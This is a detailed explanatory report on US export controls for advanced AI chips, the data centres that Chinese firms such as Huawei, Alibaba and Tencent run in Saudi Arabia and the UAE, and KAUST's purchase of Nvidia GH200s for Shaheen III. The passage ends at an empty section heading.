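# Chinese AI firms, Gulf data centres and university partnerships as routes around US chip export controls

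## What the US chip controls cover and where the Gulf stands in them

The United States has restricted the sale of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China since October 2022. Under its export controls, a seller must obtain an export licence from the US government before sending a listed chip to certain countries or buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules.

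Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) are American partners and large customers for the controlled chips. *Trump's AI thaw*, from the think tank European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), puts their spending on AI infrastructure at tens of billions of dollars. Both countries also work closely with Chinese technology companies and do not intend to give up those ties. A chip that reaches either country lawfully may therefore still be used for someone in China, and much of the US policy described here is an attempt to deal with that possibility.

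The controlled chips are accelerators, built for the calculations used in training and running AI models. Nvidia, the leading American designer, sells the best-known ones, including the H100. Training a model means feeding it large amounts of data and repeatedly adjusting its weights, the numbers inside it, until its outputs improve. According to the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), training the most advanced models requires large clusters of accelerators, and leading developers had increased the computing power behind their biggest models by many orders of magnitude in a decade. BIS added that a model's design is often public or easy to reconstruct, but its trained weights are not. A government can therefore hope to slow a rival by restricting its access to chips, since the rival cannot produce the weights without them.

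The 2022 controls covered advanced chips, computers containing them, supercomputers, and the equipment for manufacturing advanced chips. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised the 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) named weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and high-tech surveillance as the uses it wanted to hinder. The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle noted in *US-China 'tech war'* (2023) that the controls also cover products that companies make abroad wholly or partly with US technology.

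### Measuring a chip

A rule against "advanced" chips needs a number. BIS uses total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak speed by the size of the numbers it works on:

TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

Bit length is how many binary digits each number has. An H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832.

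NVIDIA's data sheet lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second for the H100, twice the figure used here. The listed figure has an asterisk, and according to a footnote in an earlier sheet, NVIDIA (2024), starred figures assume sparsity and are halved without it. Sparsity is a mode in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero. The TPP calculation here uses the figure without sparsity, which is 989.5 trillion. The data sheet's 8-bit figure gives the same TPP. It is 3,958 trillion with sparsity and 1,979 trillion without, and 1,979 × 8 is also 15,832. The two results match because the chip does twice as many operations a second when each number is half as long, and TPP multiplies operations by bit length.

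Nvidia also sells the H100 as a plug-in card, which the same data sheet rates at 1,513 trillion sparse 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 12,104. That is almost a quarter less than the figure above, so a count of "H100s" gives only an approximate measure of computing power. TPP leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips, both of which affect how well a large cluster trains a model.

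The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also apply TPP to whole fleets, because it adds up across chips. The bureau's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* describes an early 2025 scheme that gave countries allocations in TPP. The November 2026 US rule on remote access, meaning the use of chips over a network without receiving them, has a threshold of 12 million TPP, which 758 H100s would just exceed.

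### Movements, destinations and buyers

Whether a given chip needs a licence depends on how it moves, where it goes and who receives it.

An export is a shipment out of the United States, such as a server sent from California to Riyadh. If the Saudi buyer then sends the server to Shenzhen, that is a re-export, from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer takes place within one foreign country, such as when a company in Dubai hands its server to the local branch of a Chinese firm. The United States claims authority over all three, even when no American takes part. A transfer does not require a new owner. The law firm Morrison Foerster points out in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that under the November 2026 rule, a change in what a data centre does with its chips can count as a transfer, whether or not the present holder took part in the original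 sale.

BIS sorts countries into Country Groups and treats the members of a group alike. Group D lists the countries of concern in five columns. D:1 covers national security, D:2 and D:3 cover nuclear, chemical and biological matters, D:4 covers missile technology, and D:5 covers countries under a US arms embargo. China, which here includes Hong Kong but not Macau, is in D:5. Macau has its own entry. Group A lists partners, with a favoured set of them in column A:5. Since November 2023 the chip controls have covered countries in D:1, D:4 or D:5, except those that are also in A:5 or A:6.

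The current table, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, lists Saudi Arabia, Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman and Qatar in Group D. Saudi Arabia's chip licence requirement comes from its place in column D:4, which originated as a list about missiles. A Saudi company that orders an H100 server therefore needs a licence, while a Spanish one does not. The UAE was also in D:4 until 10 July 2026, when BIS moved it to A:5. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) records that BIS also freed the UAE's government and a list of approved companies from chip licensing, but kept the requirement for other buyers there.

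Two further controls depend on who the buyer is. The Entity List names organisations that nobody may supply with US technology without a licence, and Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and chip company, is on it. A Saudi distributor that sold an H100 server to Huawei's office in Riyadh would need a licence for that sale even if it had bought the server legally. A listed company can get around the list by acting through a subsidiary with another name. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule to extend its controls to affiliates of certain listed companies, but suspended it from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026, according to the Federal Register (2025).

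Under the headquarters rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced on 17 November 2023, any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau needs a licence for restricted chips wherever it operates. The Dubai subsidiary of a Hangzhou company, for example, needs a licence for its Dubai data centre and would need one in Madrid as well. In January 2025, BIS cited credible press reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries where no licence was necessary.

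For about a year, it was not entirely clear whether the headquarters rule still applied. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had folded it into a larger regulation in January 2025, then announced that May that it would not enforce the new parts of that regulation. Exporters asked whether the older requirement had gone too, which suggests that some sellers had read the announcement that way. In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that a licence was still necessary for Chinese-owned companies in every country outside the United States. The guidance did not require bona fide data-centre operators to stop using chips they already had.

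The October 2023 rule told officials to presume approval of licence applications for chips going to countries like Saudi Arabia and the UAE, and to presume denial where the buyer was headquartered in China or had a Chinese parent company. In practice, Gulf buyers seem to have had more difficulty than this wording implies. ECFR describes the late-2023 change as effectively barring Nvidia's flagship chips from both countries, with important projects halted or delayed. The two descriptions do not conflict, because an application can stall despite a presumption of approval, so the text of the rule is a poor guide to how many chips arrived.

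The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips bound for China and Macau.

### How the Gulf came under the controls

The 2022 controls on chips were aimed at China and did not mention the Gulf. The first public sign of a change came in August 2023, when Nvidia disclosed in a regulatory filing that the US government had told it of an additional licensing requirement. The requirement covered some products based on the A100 chip and its successor, the H100, going to certain customers and regions, "including some countries in the Middle East". The technology journalist Anton Shilov reported in *U.S. Bans Sales of Nvidia's H100, A100 GPUs to Middle East* that the filing did not name the countries. Nvidia expected no significant effect on its revenue.

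For some weeks, outsiders could only guess which countries were covered. John Calabrese, who teaches US foreign policy at American University in Washington, told DW that his best guess was Iran, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. BIS settled the question in October 2023 with a rule that extended the chip controls beyond China and Macau to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which include Saudi Arabia and the UAE. The rule took effect on 17 November 2023.

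The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that the wider list of destinations was "warranted to address diversion concerns" from those countries to China and Macau. Diversion is the unauthorised movement of chips from an approved buyer to another user or country. BIS added that the countries were already in these groups because of national security, missile proliferation or an arms embargo. This rationale covers the whole class of countries and is not an accusation that Saudi Arabia or the UAE passed on any chips.

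Analysts at the time saw different risks. Christopher Miller, a historian at Tufts University who wrote *Chip War*, told DW that Chinese firms might use the Middle East to get around the restrictions, and that Huawei's growing presence there added to the concern. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute in Washington doubted that officials expected either Gulf government to hand chips over deliberately. He thought they worried more about espionage, reverse engineering and unintended transfer. The reported smuggling cases involved other places. In June 2023 Reuters had found Chinese vendors who said they often got their chips from companies registered in India, Taiwan and Singapore. On this evidence, the US included the Gulf as a precaution, more because of its money and Chinese connections than because of any known diversion of chips.

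In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration issued a much broader regulation, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, and to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, whose developers do not publish them. It also introduced country allocations, measured in total processing performance (TPP). Saudi and Emirati buyers already needed licences, but under the new rule even a trustworthy applicant might find that its country had used up its allocation. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply.

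On 13 May 2025 BIS, under the Trump administration, announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. Morrison Foerster connects the decision with protests from industry and from US partners and allies. The replacement took eighteen months. In the meantime, the regulation still required a licence worldwide, but BIS enforced that requirement only for destinations in D:1, D:4 and D:5 and for companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent, as the Federal Register confirmed in July 2026. BIS enforced the requirement for Saudi Arabia throughout.

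The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, formally rescinded the earlier rule. (It uses "Super Intelligence" where older rules have "Artificial Intelligence" because an executive order changed the official term.) It removed the worldwide licence requirement and returned to licensing by Country Group. It also added five countries where BIS sees an unacceptable risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. No Gulf state is among the five, but this does not indicate greater trust in Saudi Arabia, which is already subject to the licence requirement as a member of Country Group D:4.

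A Saudi buyer has needed a licence continuously since November 2023, under two administrations with very different views on such sales, but Washington has become more willing to grant one. By late 2025, ECFR reported, both Gulf states had permission to import hundreds of thousands of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips a year, on the assurance that none would go on to China.

### How a Chinese user might benefit from Gulf computing

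That assurance concerns the hardware. A user in China, or a Chinese company in the Gulf, could benefit from computing in the Gulf in several ways, some of which don't require a restricted chip to change hands or even be present.

Resale is the simplest route around the controls. A buyer in the Gulf resells restricted accelerators either to China, which is a re-export, or to a Chinese company's local branch, which is an in-country transfer. Both are illegal without a licence. BIS had this kind of diversion in mind in 2023.

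A Chinese company may instead build its own data centre in Riyadh or Dubai. Under the headquarters rule, it needs a licence to install H100s there. But if it installs only Huawei's Ascend accelerators, or ordinary servers for websites and storage, the site contains no restricted American chips. A Chinese data centre in the Gulf is therefore weak evidence of access to American computing unless we know what hardware it contains.

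A Gulf university buys restricted accelerators under its own licence, and its Chinese students or researchers use them through their university accounts. The chips stay in place, and nobody sells anything to a Chinese company. The relevant questions are who the user is, what the licence allows and whether the results serve someone outside the university.

A local partner, such as a Gulf AI company, is harder to classify. It may lawfully own American accelerators and also have Chinese investors, suppliers or research collaborators. Those Chinese parties could gain time on the machines, which involves restricted chips. They could instead receive a finished model, or the knowledge of the engineers who trained it, without getting a chip or access to one. The AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled some closed model weights, but BIS removed that control when it rescinded the rule.

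Lastly, a Chinese company can rent accelerators in a Gulf data centre and use them from China over the internet. It may use large numbers of restricted chips without receiving any, so controls on shipments do little to stop it. The November 2026 rule requires a licence for data centres that supply such customers on a large scale. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way of bringing remote use into line with the controls on physical shipments. As early as August 2023, Shilov reported US concern that Chinese companies would train their models abroad, where the chips were, and then take the technology home.

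## Data centres built by Huawei and other Chinese companies in Saudi Arabia and the UAE

Huawei opened its first public cloud data centre in the Middle East on 4 September 2023, in Riyadh, within days of the news that Nvidia needed extra US licences for the region. A public cloud rents out storage, software and computing power over a network. Four other Chinese companies, Alibaba, Tencent, SenseTime and ByteDance, have set up or announced operations in Saudi Arabia, the UAE or both. Public accounts of these projects often include the customers and sometimes the money involved, but not which accelerators the projects use, which matters most for the US chip controls.

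### Huawei's cloud region in Riyadh

Huawei announced in February 2023 that it would invest $400 million in its Saudi cloud region, the data centres that serve customers in that area. The technology news site Verdict reported the sum when the Riyadh site opened, and counted the site as Huawei's 30th cloud data centre worldwide. Utkarsha Mahajan, a doctoral researcher writing in the Indian magazine The Week, described the $400 million as planned investment up to 2028. *How China's tech giants wired the Gulf*, by Tye Graham and P.W. Singer in Defense One, dates the package to autumn 2024, apparently by mistake. None of these accounts gives the amount Huawei has spent.

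Huawei's Riyadh data centre serves clients in Saudi Arabia and elsewhere in the Middle East, North Africa and Central Asia, Deng reported in the South China Morning Post article *Huawei's cloud unit opens new data centre in Riyadh*. Huawei's five-year targets were 200,000 new developers, 1,000 local partners and 2,000 start-ups. At the same event, it introduced a version of its Pangu AI model trained to handle Arabic. A company representative told reporters that Huawei wanted to help Chinese companies enter the Saudi market, so it was looking for Chinese customers in Riyadh from the start.

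Huawei has been on the Entity List since 2019, so any AI work at the site most likely runs on its own Ascend chips. This is an inference, and Huawei may have served the Arabic model from machines in another country.

The Saudi government has supported the relationship at a high level. During President Xi Jinping's visit in December 2022, Saudi Arabia signed a memorandum with Huawei on cloud computing, AI and technology for Saudi cities, according to the political economist El Kadi (2025), in *Local Agency Is Shaping China's Digital Footprint in the Gulf*. In 2026 the Saudi communications minister, Abdullah Alswaha, met Huawei's David Wang in Shenzhen to discuss further cooperation on AI and cloud computing. The Saudi Ministry of Communications and Information Technology's own account, *Communications Minister Meets with Chinese Tech Giants* (2026), adds that he discussed possible joint work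 on AI chips with another Chinese company, Intellifusion. It reports no purchase from either company.

In the UAE, Huawei's documented business is mostly in telecommunications and city surveillance. Mahajan lists the Emirati operator Du among Huawei's partners. Huawei also worked with G42, Abu Dhabi's state-backed AI company, until G42 ended the relationship in order to obtain American chips.

### Alibaba, Tencent, SenseTime and ByteDance

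Alibaba Cloud entered Saudi Arabia before Huawei's cloud did. It arrived in 2022 through a joint venture with the state-controlled operator Saudi Telecom, according to the Financial Times' *'Strings attached': Saudi Arabia steps up demands in tech deals with China*. El Kadi calls it the first major "hyperscaler", or operator of a very large cloud network, to enter the Saudi market. The venture, the Saudi Cloud Computing Company, runs two data centres in Riyadh. Graham and Singer say its users include government ministries, banks, retail chains and energy companies that use it for data analysis. The Financial Times counted Alibaba among the Chinese groups with Saudi deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars, but gave no separate figure for the venture. Alibaba also opened a new data centre in Dubai in 2025, according to Mahajan, who does not name a partner or give the cost.

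In May 2025, Graham and Singer described Tencent Cloud's $150 million Saudi commitment as a pledge for a data centre in two separate zones, with gaming, streaming and social media as its main business. By September 2026, Semafor's *Chinese tech firms deepen ties in Saudi Arabia* (2026) described the $150 million as already invested. That month Tencent also obtained a Saudi licence to operate a cloud business serving government and financial clients, which has no bearing on US export licences. Tencent was still adding capacity in Riyadh two months later, when Jambi (2026), in *Tencent Cloud expands Riyadh infrastructure amid global AI growth*, reported that its active overseas customers had doubled in a year.

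SenseTime, known for facial recognition, is mainly a software company, and its Gulf presence consists of offices, engineers and contracts. In 2022 it raised $207 million for a joint venture with the Saudi Company for Artificial Intelligence, part of the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. The Financial Times reported that SenseTime must buy out the Saudi stake if the venture has not gone public or found a buyer after seven years. SenseTime also won work on Neom, the planned Saudi megacity, and announced a UAE research headquarters for Europe, the Middle East and Africa that would create hundreds of jobs over five years. Because SenseTime is based in Hong Kong, the headquarters rule covers its Gulf subsidiaries.

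The newest of these projects belongs to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Its business cloud arm, BytePlus, signed a partnership with the Saudi operator Mobily on 1 September 2026, during LEAP, a large technology conference in Riyadh. *Chinese tech companies plant deeper roots in Saudi Arabia* (Semafor, 2026) calls it BytePlus's first physical cloud infrastructure in the Middle East. The Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (الاقتصادية, 2026) reported that the service will use Mobily's existing data centres and network, so BytePlus will not build its own, and that it will target media, AI and gaming customers in Saudi Arabia. The companies promised to support applications that need a lot of computing power, which suggests some accelerators, but the newspaper did not give a chip model or a sum of money.

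Many other agreements have even less to do with data centres. In June 2026 Saudi Arabia's National Housing Company signed cooperation agreements with ByteDance, Huawei and Lenovo on city management and AI planning. Chang (2026), in *Saudi Arabia signs construction, smart-city deals with Chinese firms*, reported $507 million of agreements from the same trip, but that money was for housing and construction.

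### What the two sides gain

Laws in Saudi Arabia and the UAE require companies to keep personal data in the country, with strict conditions on sending it abroad. The UAE's central bank also requires banks to process their customers' data there. A cloud company that wants to serve these businesses therefore needs local servers. Graham and Singer present local storage as a particular selling point of Chinese vendors. But El Kadi interviewed managers at Chinese and American firms and found that both had adapted to the same demand, and the expansion of Amazon and Microsoft in the region supports her finding. She also notes that wide exceptions in the privacy laws give the two governments access to much of the data the companies store.

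Chinese companies have a clearer advantage on price. Some analysts cited by El Kadi estimate that Chinese digital technology is about 30 percent cheaper than rival products, although the gap varies by product. Chinese state-backed banks also sometimes finance projects. Graham and Singer write that Chinese companies now often join projects as partners or shareholders and cover much of the start-up cost, which they expect to recover through service contracts and fees.

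Gulf partners also want technical skills. Five industry insiders told the Financial Times that Saudi investors were attaching stricter conditions to their money, in some cases requiring Chinese companies to share technical expertise with their Saudi partners. One venture capital investor thought Chinese companies were more willing than Western ones to hand over intellectual property. The training programmes often have large targets. SenseTime's venture aims to teach 30,000 Saudi students the basics of machine learning, and Alibaba Cloud expected its programme to reach 55,000 people across the Middle East and Africa in three years.

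The Chinese companies gained customers when, according to the Financial Times, domestic sales were weak and investment was scarce. Karim Alwadi, an academic in Beijing, told Semafor that Gulf state funds and family offices will invest alongside Chinese technology firms, which is less common in China, and that the region is a gateway to other developing markets. A ministry or bank in Riyadh is also a useful reference for a company trying to win similar clients in Africa or South Asia.

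These operations are small compared with the American ones. Amazon Web Services alone is building $5.3 billion of data centres in Saudi Arabia, nearly ten times the announced Huawei and Tencent figures combined. In *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*, Lee (2026) used a database of dozens of agreements involving Chinese technology companies in Saudi Arabia and the UAE since 2018, and judged the engagement broad but not deep. The terms of many of the deals are not public. The largest contract with a disclosed value was SenseTime's 2022 venture. Much of the activity was in surveillance and smart cities, which need far less computing power than training a leading AI model.

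### Huawei's attempts to sell Ascend chips

Huawei rents cloud customers time on machines it owns. In 2025 it also tried to sell accelerators to Gulf buyers, according to a July Bloomberg News article republished by Advisor Perspectives (2025). The article was based on about half a dozen anonymous sources.

Huawei had reportedly approached potential customers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand about the Ascend 910B, an older model, in quantities in the low thousands. It was unwilling to export the better 910C because supplies were short and it was keeping them for Chinese firms that could not buy the best American chips. Foreign customers could instead have remote access to CloudMatrix 384, a system in China built from 910Cs. A Gulf customer would then be using accelerators in China, the reverse of the usual American worry that Chinese firms will use accelerators in the Gulf.

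Huawei had not sold any of the chips when Bloomberg published its report. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi had shown no interest. One person described Huawei's talks with the Saudi Data and AI Authority, a government agency, as advanced, but an agency spokesperson said the matter was outside its current scope. Saudi Arabia and the UAE had recently struck deals for well over a million Nvidia and AMD chips over several years, so even a successful Huawei pitch would have added well under one percent to that total.

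Short supply was a large part of the problem. A senior US official estimated that Huawei could make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while demand within China exceeded a million. The estimate did not include 2.9 million 910B dies, the pieces of silicon that hold a chip's circuits, that Huawei had stockpiled from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. That stockpile may help explain why the 910B was the model Huawei could spare.

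By August 2026, Huawei had spent more than a year trying to sell Ascend chips abroad without completing a deal, according to *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026). It had offered Egypt 2,008 chips, at least 1,408 of them from its newer 950 series, and a sale would have been the first confirmed export of Ascend chips anywhere. Stan put the capability of the whole order at roughly that of a few hundred top Nvidia processors. By mid-September, Egypt had announced a $1 billion AI data centre built on Nvidia technology, Lee reported.

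In May 2025, Asia Times (2025) reported a claim in Chinese media that Ascend chips had 30 percent of the Saudi market, mainly because of a project in Neom. The claim included no chip count and no definition of the market. It is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's finding two months later that Huawei was still looking for its first Gulf buyer, and it is weak evidence that any chips were delivered. Huawei could have installed Ascend chips in its own Riyadh data centre without selling any to a customer, but nobody has publicly confirmed this.

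Huawei also has fewer likely buyers now. Before HUMAIN, the AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, received approval for American chips, it pledged not to buy Huawei equipment, according to Mahajan.

### The US guidance on using Ascend chips

On 13 May 2025, the day it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS warned companies against using Huawei's accelerators. The warning, *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), applied an existing ban. General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to buy, sell, finance, store, use, transport or service an item covered by US export rules while knowing that someone has broken, or is about to break, those rules in connection with it.

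US export controls can cover products made abroad with US technology. BIS reasoned that they probably cover a Chinese chip, because its designer used US software or the factory used equipment derived from US technology. If the chip is also powerful enough to fall under the controls on accelerators, the designer probably needed a licence to send the design files to the factory, and the factory needed another to send back the finished chips. A licence could also be required if a company on the Entity List, such as Huawei, was involved. BIS concluded that, without the required licences, the chips had likely been produced in violation of the controls.

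Under the export rules, a buyer's knowledge includes an awareness that a violation is highly probable. *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (Lichtenbaum, 2025) explains that BIS made it much harder for a buyer to plead ignorance by publishing its reasoning. Peter Lichtenbaum, a lawyer who once ran export administration at the Commerce Department, compares this method with a list that BIS published after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. The list identified aircraft that had flown into Russia in apparent breach of US controls, which put on notice every company that might refuel or repair them.

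BIS named three models, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, but called the list illustrative. The presumption covers any chip above the control threshold from a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. It could therefore also cover the newer 950 series, which is not on the list. Before acquiring or using such a chip, a company should confirm with its supplier that the necessary US authorisations exist. BIS promised not to pursue anyone who obtains a chip solely to test its technical capabilities. Otherwise, penalties can include fines, imprisonment and loss of export privileges.

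The last of these is probably the most serious for a Gulf buyer, because a Saudi agency that installed a few thousand 910Bs could lose access to far larger numbers of Nvidia chips. The threat is weaker against an organisation that has no prospect of buying American accelerators anyway.

The scope of the prohibition is less certain. An early version of BIS's announcement said that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" could break US rules. Bloomberg reported that BIS removed the phrase after Beijing protested, but the guidance is still addressed to companies "in the United States and abroad", so the edit seems to have changed the tone more than the scope. BIS officials later told industry groups that they would also object to supplying parts for a third party to build into a server with Ascend chips, or to updating software that supports them. Lichtenbaum finds the legal basis for this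 unclear, because the supplier of a part is arguably not using or servicing the chip itself. The guidance also does not mention cloud customers. A Saudi company that rents Ascend capacity from Huawei uses the chip in the everyday sense but never buys or holds one, so it is unclear whether the prohibition applies to it.

### Are there American accelerators in the Chinese data centres?

The May 2025 guidance was meant to slow the spread of Chinese chips, not to keep American chips from Chinese companies. Public debate about the Gulf often confuses the two aims. If Huawei installed 2,000 Ascend 910Bs in Riyadh, it would gain customers and influence, and an American supplier might lose a sale. But China would have no more access to restricted US chips than before, and developers in China might go without those 2,000 chips, because Chinese demand for accelerators exceeds supply. If Alibaba installed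 2,000 H100s there, a Chinese company would control hardware that the US has tried to deny it.

Mahajan, like Graham and Singer, treats data centres, telephone networks, cameras and software as parts of a single Chinese presence. That is reasonable if the concern is political influence or spying. For instance, Graham and Singer report that American commanders worry that Chinese telecommunications equipment near US bases in Bahrain and Abu Dhabi might pick up military signals. That concern would be the same even if there were no accelerators in the Gulf.

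None of the published accounts of the Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent, SenseTime and BytePlus operations identifies a restricted American accelerator at a Gulf site. This is only weak evidence that there are none, since cloud companies don't usually publish inventories. Some older chips could also be there lawfully. Alibaba's Riyadh venture, for example, began in 2022, before Saudi buyers needed a licence. Nobody has reported that it bought Nvidia A100s, but it could probably have done so legally in its first year, and the May 2026 guidance would not require it to stop using them.

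Since November 2023, the Saudi Cloud Computing Company would have needed a licence for such chips regardless of who controls it, because it is in Saudi Arabia. BytePlus is a harder case. If Mobily owned accelerators under its own licence and BytePlus sold time on them, ByteDance would not receive any chips, so the rules on remote access would matter more than those on shipments.

What comes closest to a documented case of a Chinese AI company using American hardware is in Dammam, on the Saudi east coast. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025, had begun operating through the data centres of Aramco Digital, the Saudi state oil company's technology arm, according to IntelliNews' *Saudi Arabia announces $14.9bn tech investments, DeepSeek opens in Gulf*. Officials announced this at the LEAP conference on 9 February 2025, where Aramco Digital's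 former chief executive, Tareq Amin, said that the data stayed in the country.

Aramco had American accelerators. Al Khowaiter (2025), in *Remarks by Ahmad Al Khowaiter at LEAP 2025*, told the same conference that the company operated several Nvidia SuperPODs, large ready-made clusters, and had completed an AI centre with Groq. Groq is a Californian company whose chips run finished models rather than train them, and Asia Times also places its centre in Dammam. DeepSeek's model may well have run on Groq's chips, but neither IntelliNews nor Al Khowaiter says which hardware it used.

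Even if Aramco ran R1 on American chips in Dammam, DeepSeek would not have gained much computing power. R1 has open weights, so Aramco could download and run it without giving DeepSeek access to its computers. DeepSeek would gain users and reputation. Training a new model there would have let DeepSeek use American chips for its own development, but there is no public evidence that it trained anything in Dammam.

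HUMAIN has since adopted much the same distinction. Semafor reported that, to obtain its US export licences, HUMAIN agreed not to let anyone train Chinese frontier models (the most advanced ones) on its computers. It still plans to offer customers Chinese open models from its Saudi data centres. In September 2026 it commissioned an Arabic-language model from the Chinese developer MiniMax. Semafor did not report where MiniMax would train the model, or whether it would count as a frontier model under HUMAIN's agreement.

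## The accelerators bought by Gulf universities and research institutes

King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia has published the model and number of its American accelerators, unlike the Chinese cloud companies in the Gulf. Its supercomputer, Shaheen III, contains about 2,800 Nvidia GH200 chips, which KAUST took ownership of in October 2025 under a US export licence. Press reports from 2023 instead describe an order for at least 3,000 H100s. If those were two separate purchases, KAUST would have about twice as many chips as it has announced.

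### The report of 3,000 H100s

The figure of 3,000 comes from a Financial Times article, which Third Way's *Navigating the US-China AI Race in the Gulf* dates to 14 August 2023. Today in the Markets republished the full text as *Saudi Arabia and UAE race to buy Nvidia chips to power AI ambitions*. Two unnamed people close to KAUST's AI labs said that the university would receive 3,000 H100s by the end of 2023, worth about $120 million in total, or $40,000 each. Unnamed people close to the university also said that it already owned at least 200 of the older A100s. KAUST did not immediately respond to questions. The article also reported that KAUST was building Shaheen III, which would run "700 Grace Hoppers".

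Other outlets then repeated the number. Data Center Dynamics' *Report Saudi Arabia acquires 3000 Nvidia GPUs UAE buys thousands* credited the Financial Times. DW wrote in October 2023, without giving a source, that KAUST was due to get 3,000 H100s by the end of the year. These accounts probably all come from the same few people.

KAUST had placed the order for Shaheen III a year earlier. In September 2022 Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), an American computer maker, announced that the university had chosen it to build the machine. "Grace Hopper" is Nvidia's name for a module that joins an ordinary processor, Grace, to a Hopper GPU (graphics processing unit), the type of accelerator in the H100. Nvidia sells the module as the GH200 and calls it a superchip. According to insideHPC's *'Shaheen III'* (2022), the order was for 704 GPU nodes, the separate computers that make up a cluster, with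 four Grace Hoppers in each:

704 nodes × 4 superchips = 2,816 superchips

The "700 Grace Hoppers" were therefore almost certainly nodes mistaken for chips. When HPE announced the order, Data Center Dynamics' *Saudi university KAUST taps HPE Cray for 100 petaflops Shaheen III supercomputer* had already reported a total of more than 2,800 chips.

TOP500, the twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, lists 574,464 cores for the GPU section of the finished Shaheen III. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* explains that the list's core counts include the GPUs' internal processing units as well as the cores of the ordinary processors. A GH200 has 72 cores in its Grace processor and 132 such units in its GPU, or 204 in total, so 574,464 cores correspond to exactly 2,816 GH200s. KAUST's own figure of 2,800 seems to be rounded.

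The 3,000 H100s were probably these same superchips, described loosely. The numbers are close, and each GH200 contains a GPU of the H100's generation. At $40,000 each, 2,816 chips would cost about $113 million, close to the reported $120 million. When the Financial Times returned to the subject in October 2023, KAUST answered questions about its chips by describing the HPE contract. The university said that HPE had chosen Nvidia's chips and that KAUST was not buying from Nvidia directly (Kerr, Al-Atrush and colleagues, 2023, *Saudi-China collaboration raises concerns about access to AI chips*). KAUST had not yet received the order.

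KAUST's plans that autumn also suggest a second purchase was unlikely. In the presentation *HPC / AI Activities at KAUST & the Middle East*, Jysoo Lee (2023), the head of KAUST's research computing facilities, described Shaheen III as a single system that would take over scientific work from the supercomputer Shaheen II and AI work from Ibex, a smaller cluster. The presentation listed the 704 GPU nodes and no separate H100s.

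A second order is still possible, because the August article listed the H100s and the Grace Hoppers separately and "at least 3,000" is more than 2,816. But no public account describes the delivery of a second order, and KAUST's 2025 announcement of its new machine mentions only the GH200s.

### Three years from order to delivery

KAUST chose HPE a month before the first US chip controls and more than a year before the controls covered Saudi Arabia. HPE expected the whole machine to be running in 2023. If it had delivered the GPUs by the middle of that year, it would probably not have needed an export licence.

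HPE finished the other half of Shaheen III on time, and it began operating in 2023. It has 4,608 nodes with AMD CPUs and no accelerators. By September 2023, Jysoo Lee was giving 2024 as the date for the GPU section. The licence requirement took effect two months later, before the GPUs had been delivered.

KAUST completed its acceptance of the GPUs and took ownership of them from HPE in October 2025, about two years late. KAUST's announcement, *Top-ranked Arab university unveils Middle East's most powerful supercomputer*, does not attribute any of the delay to licensing. It says that the transfer complied fully with the conditions of a BIS export licence, but does not give the conditions, the date of the licence, or the date the chips reached Saudi Arabia. The chips may have arrived some time before the change of ownership.

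In October 2023, some people at KAUST told Kerr and colleagues they had warned the university's leaders that it could lose the supercomputer because of its Chinese relationships. A later president, Edward Byrne, signalled soon after his appointment that KAUST would cut its ties with China if they endangered its supply of American chips, according to GZERO Media's *A Saudi tech institute chooses the US over China*. The licence eventually came through, but these accounts do not show whether the change of attitude helped.

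The GPU section of Shaheen III entered the TOP500 list in November 2025 at 18th, and first in the Middle East. By June 2026 it had fallen to 22nd with the same score, because faster machines had joined the list. *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (Roach, 2026) reports that another faster machine, the US Department of Energy's Lux, entered at 14th in November 2026, so Shaheen III has probably slipped to 23rd or lower.

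### How much AI training Shaheen III could do

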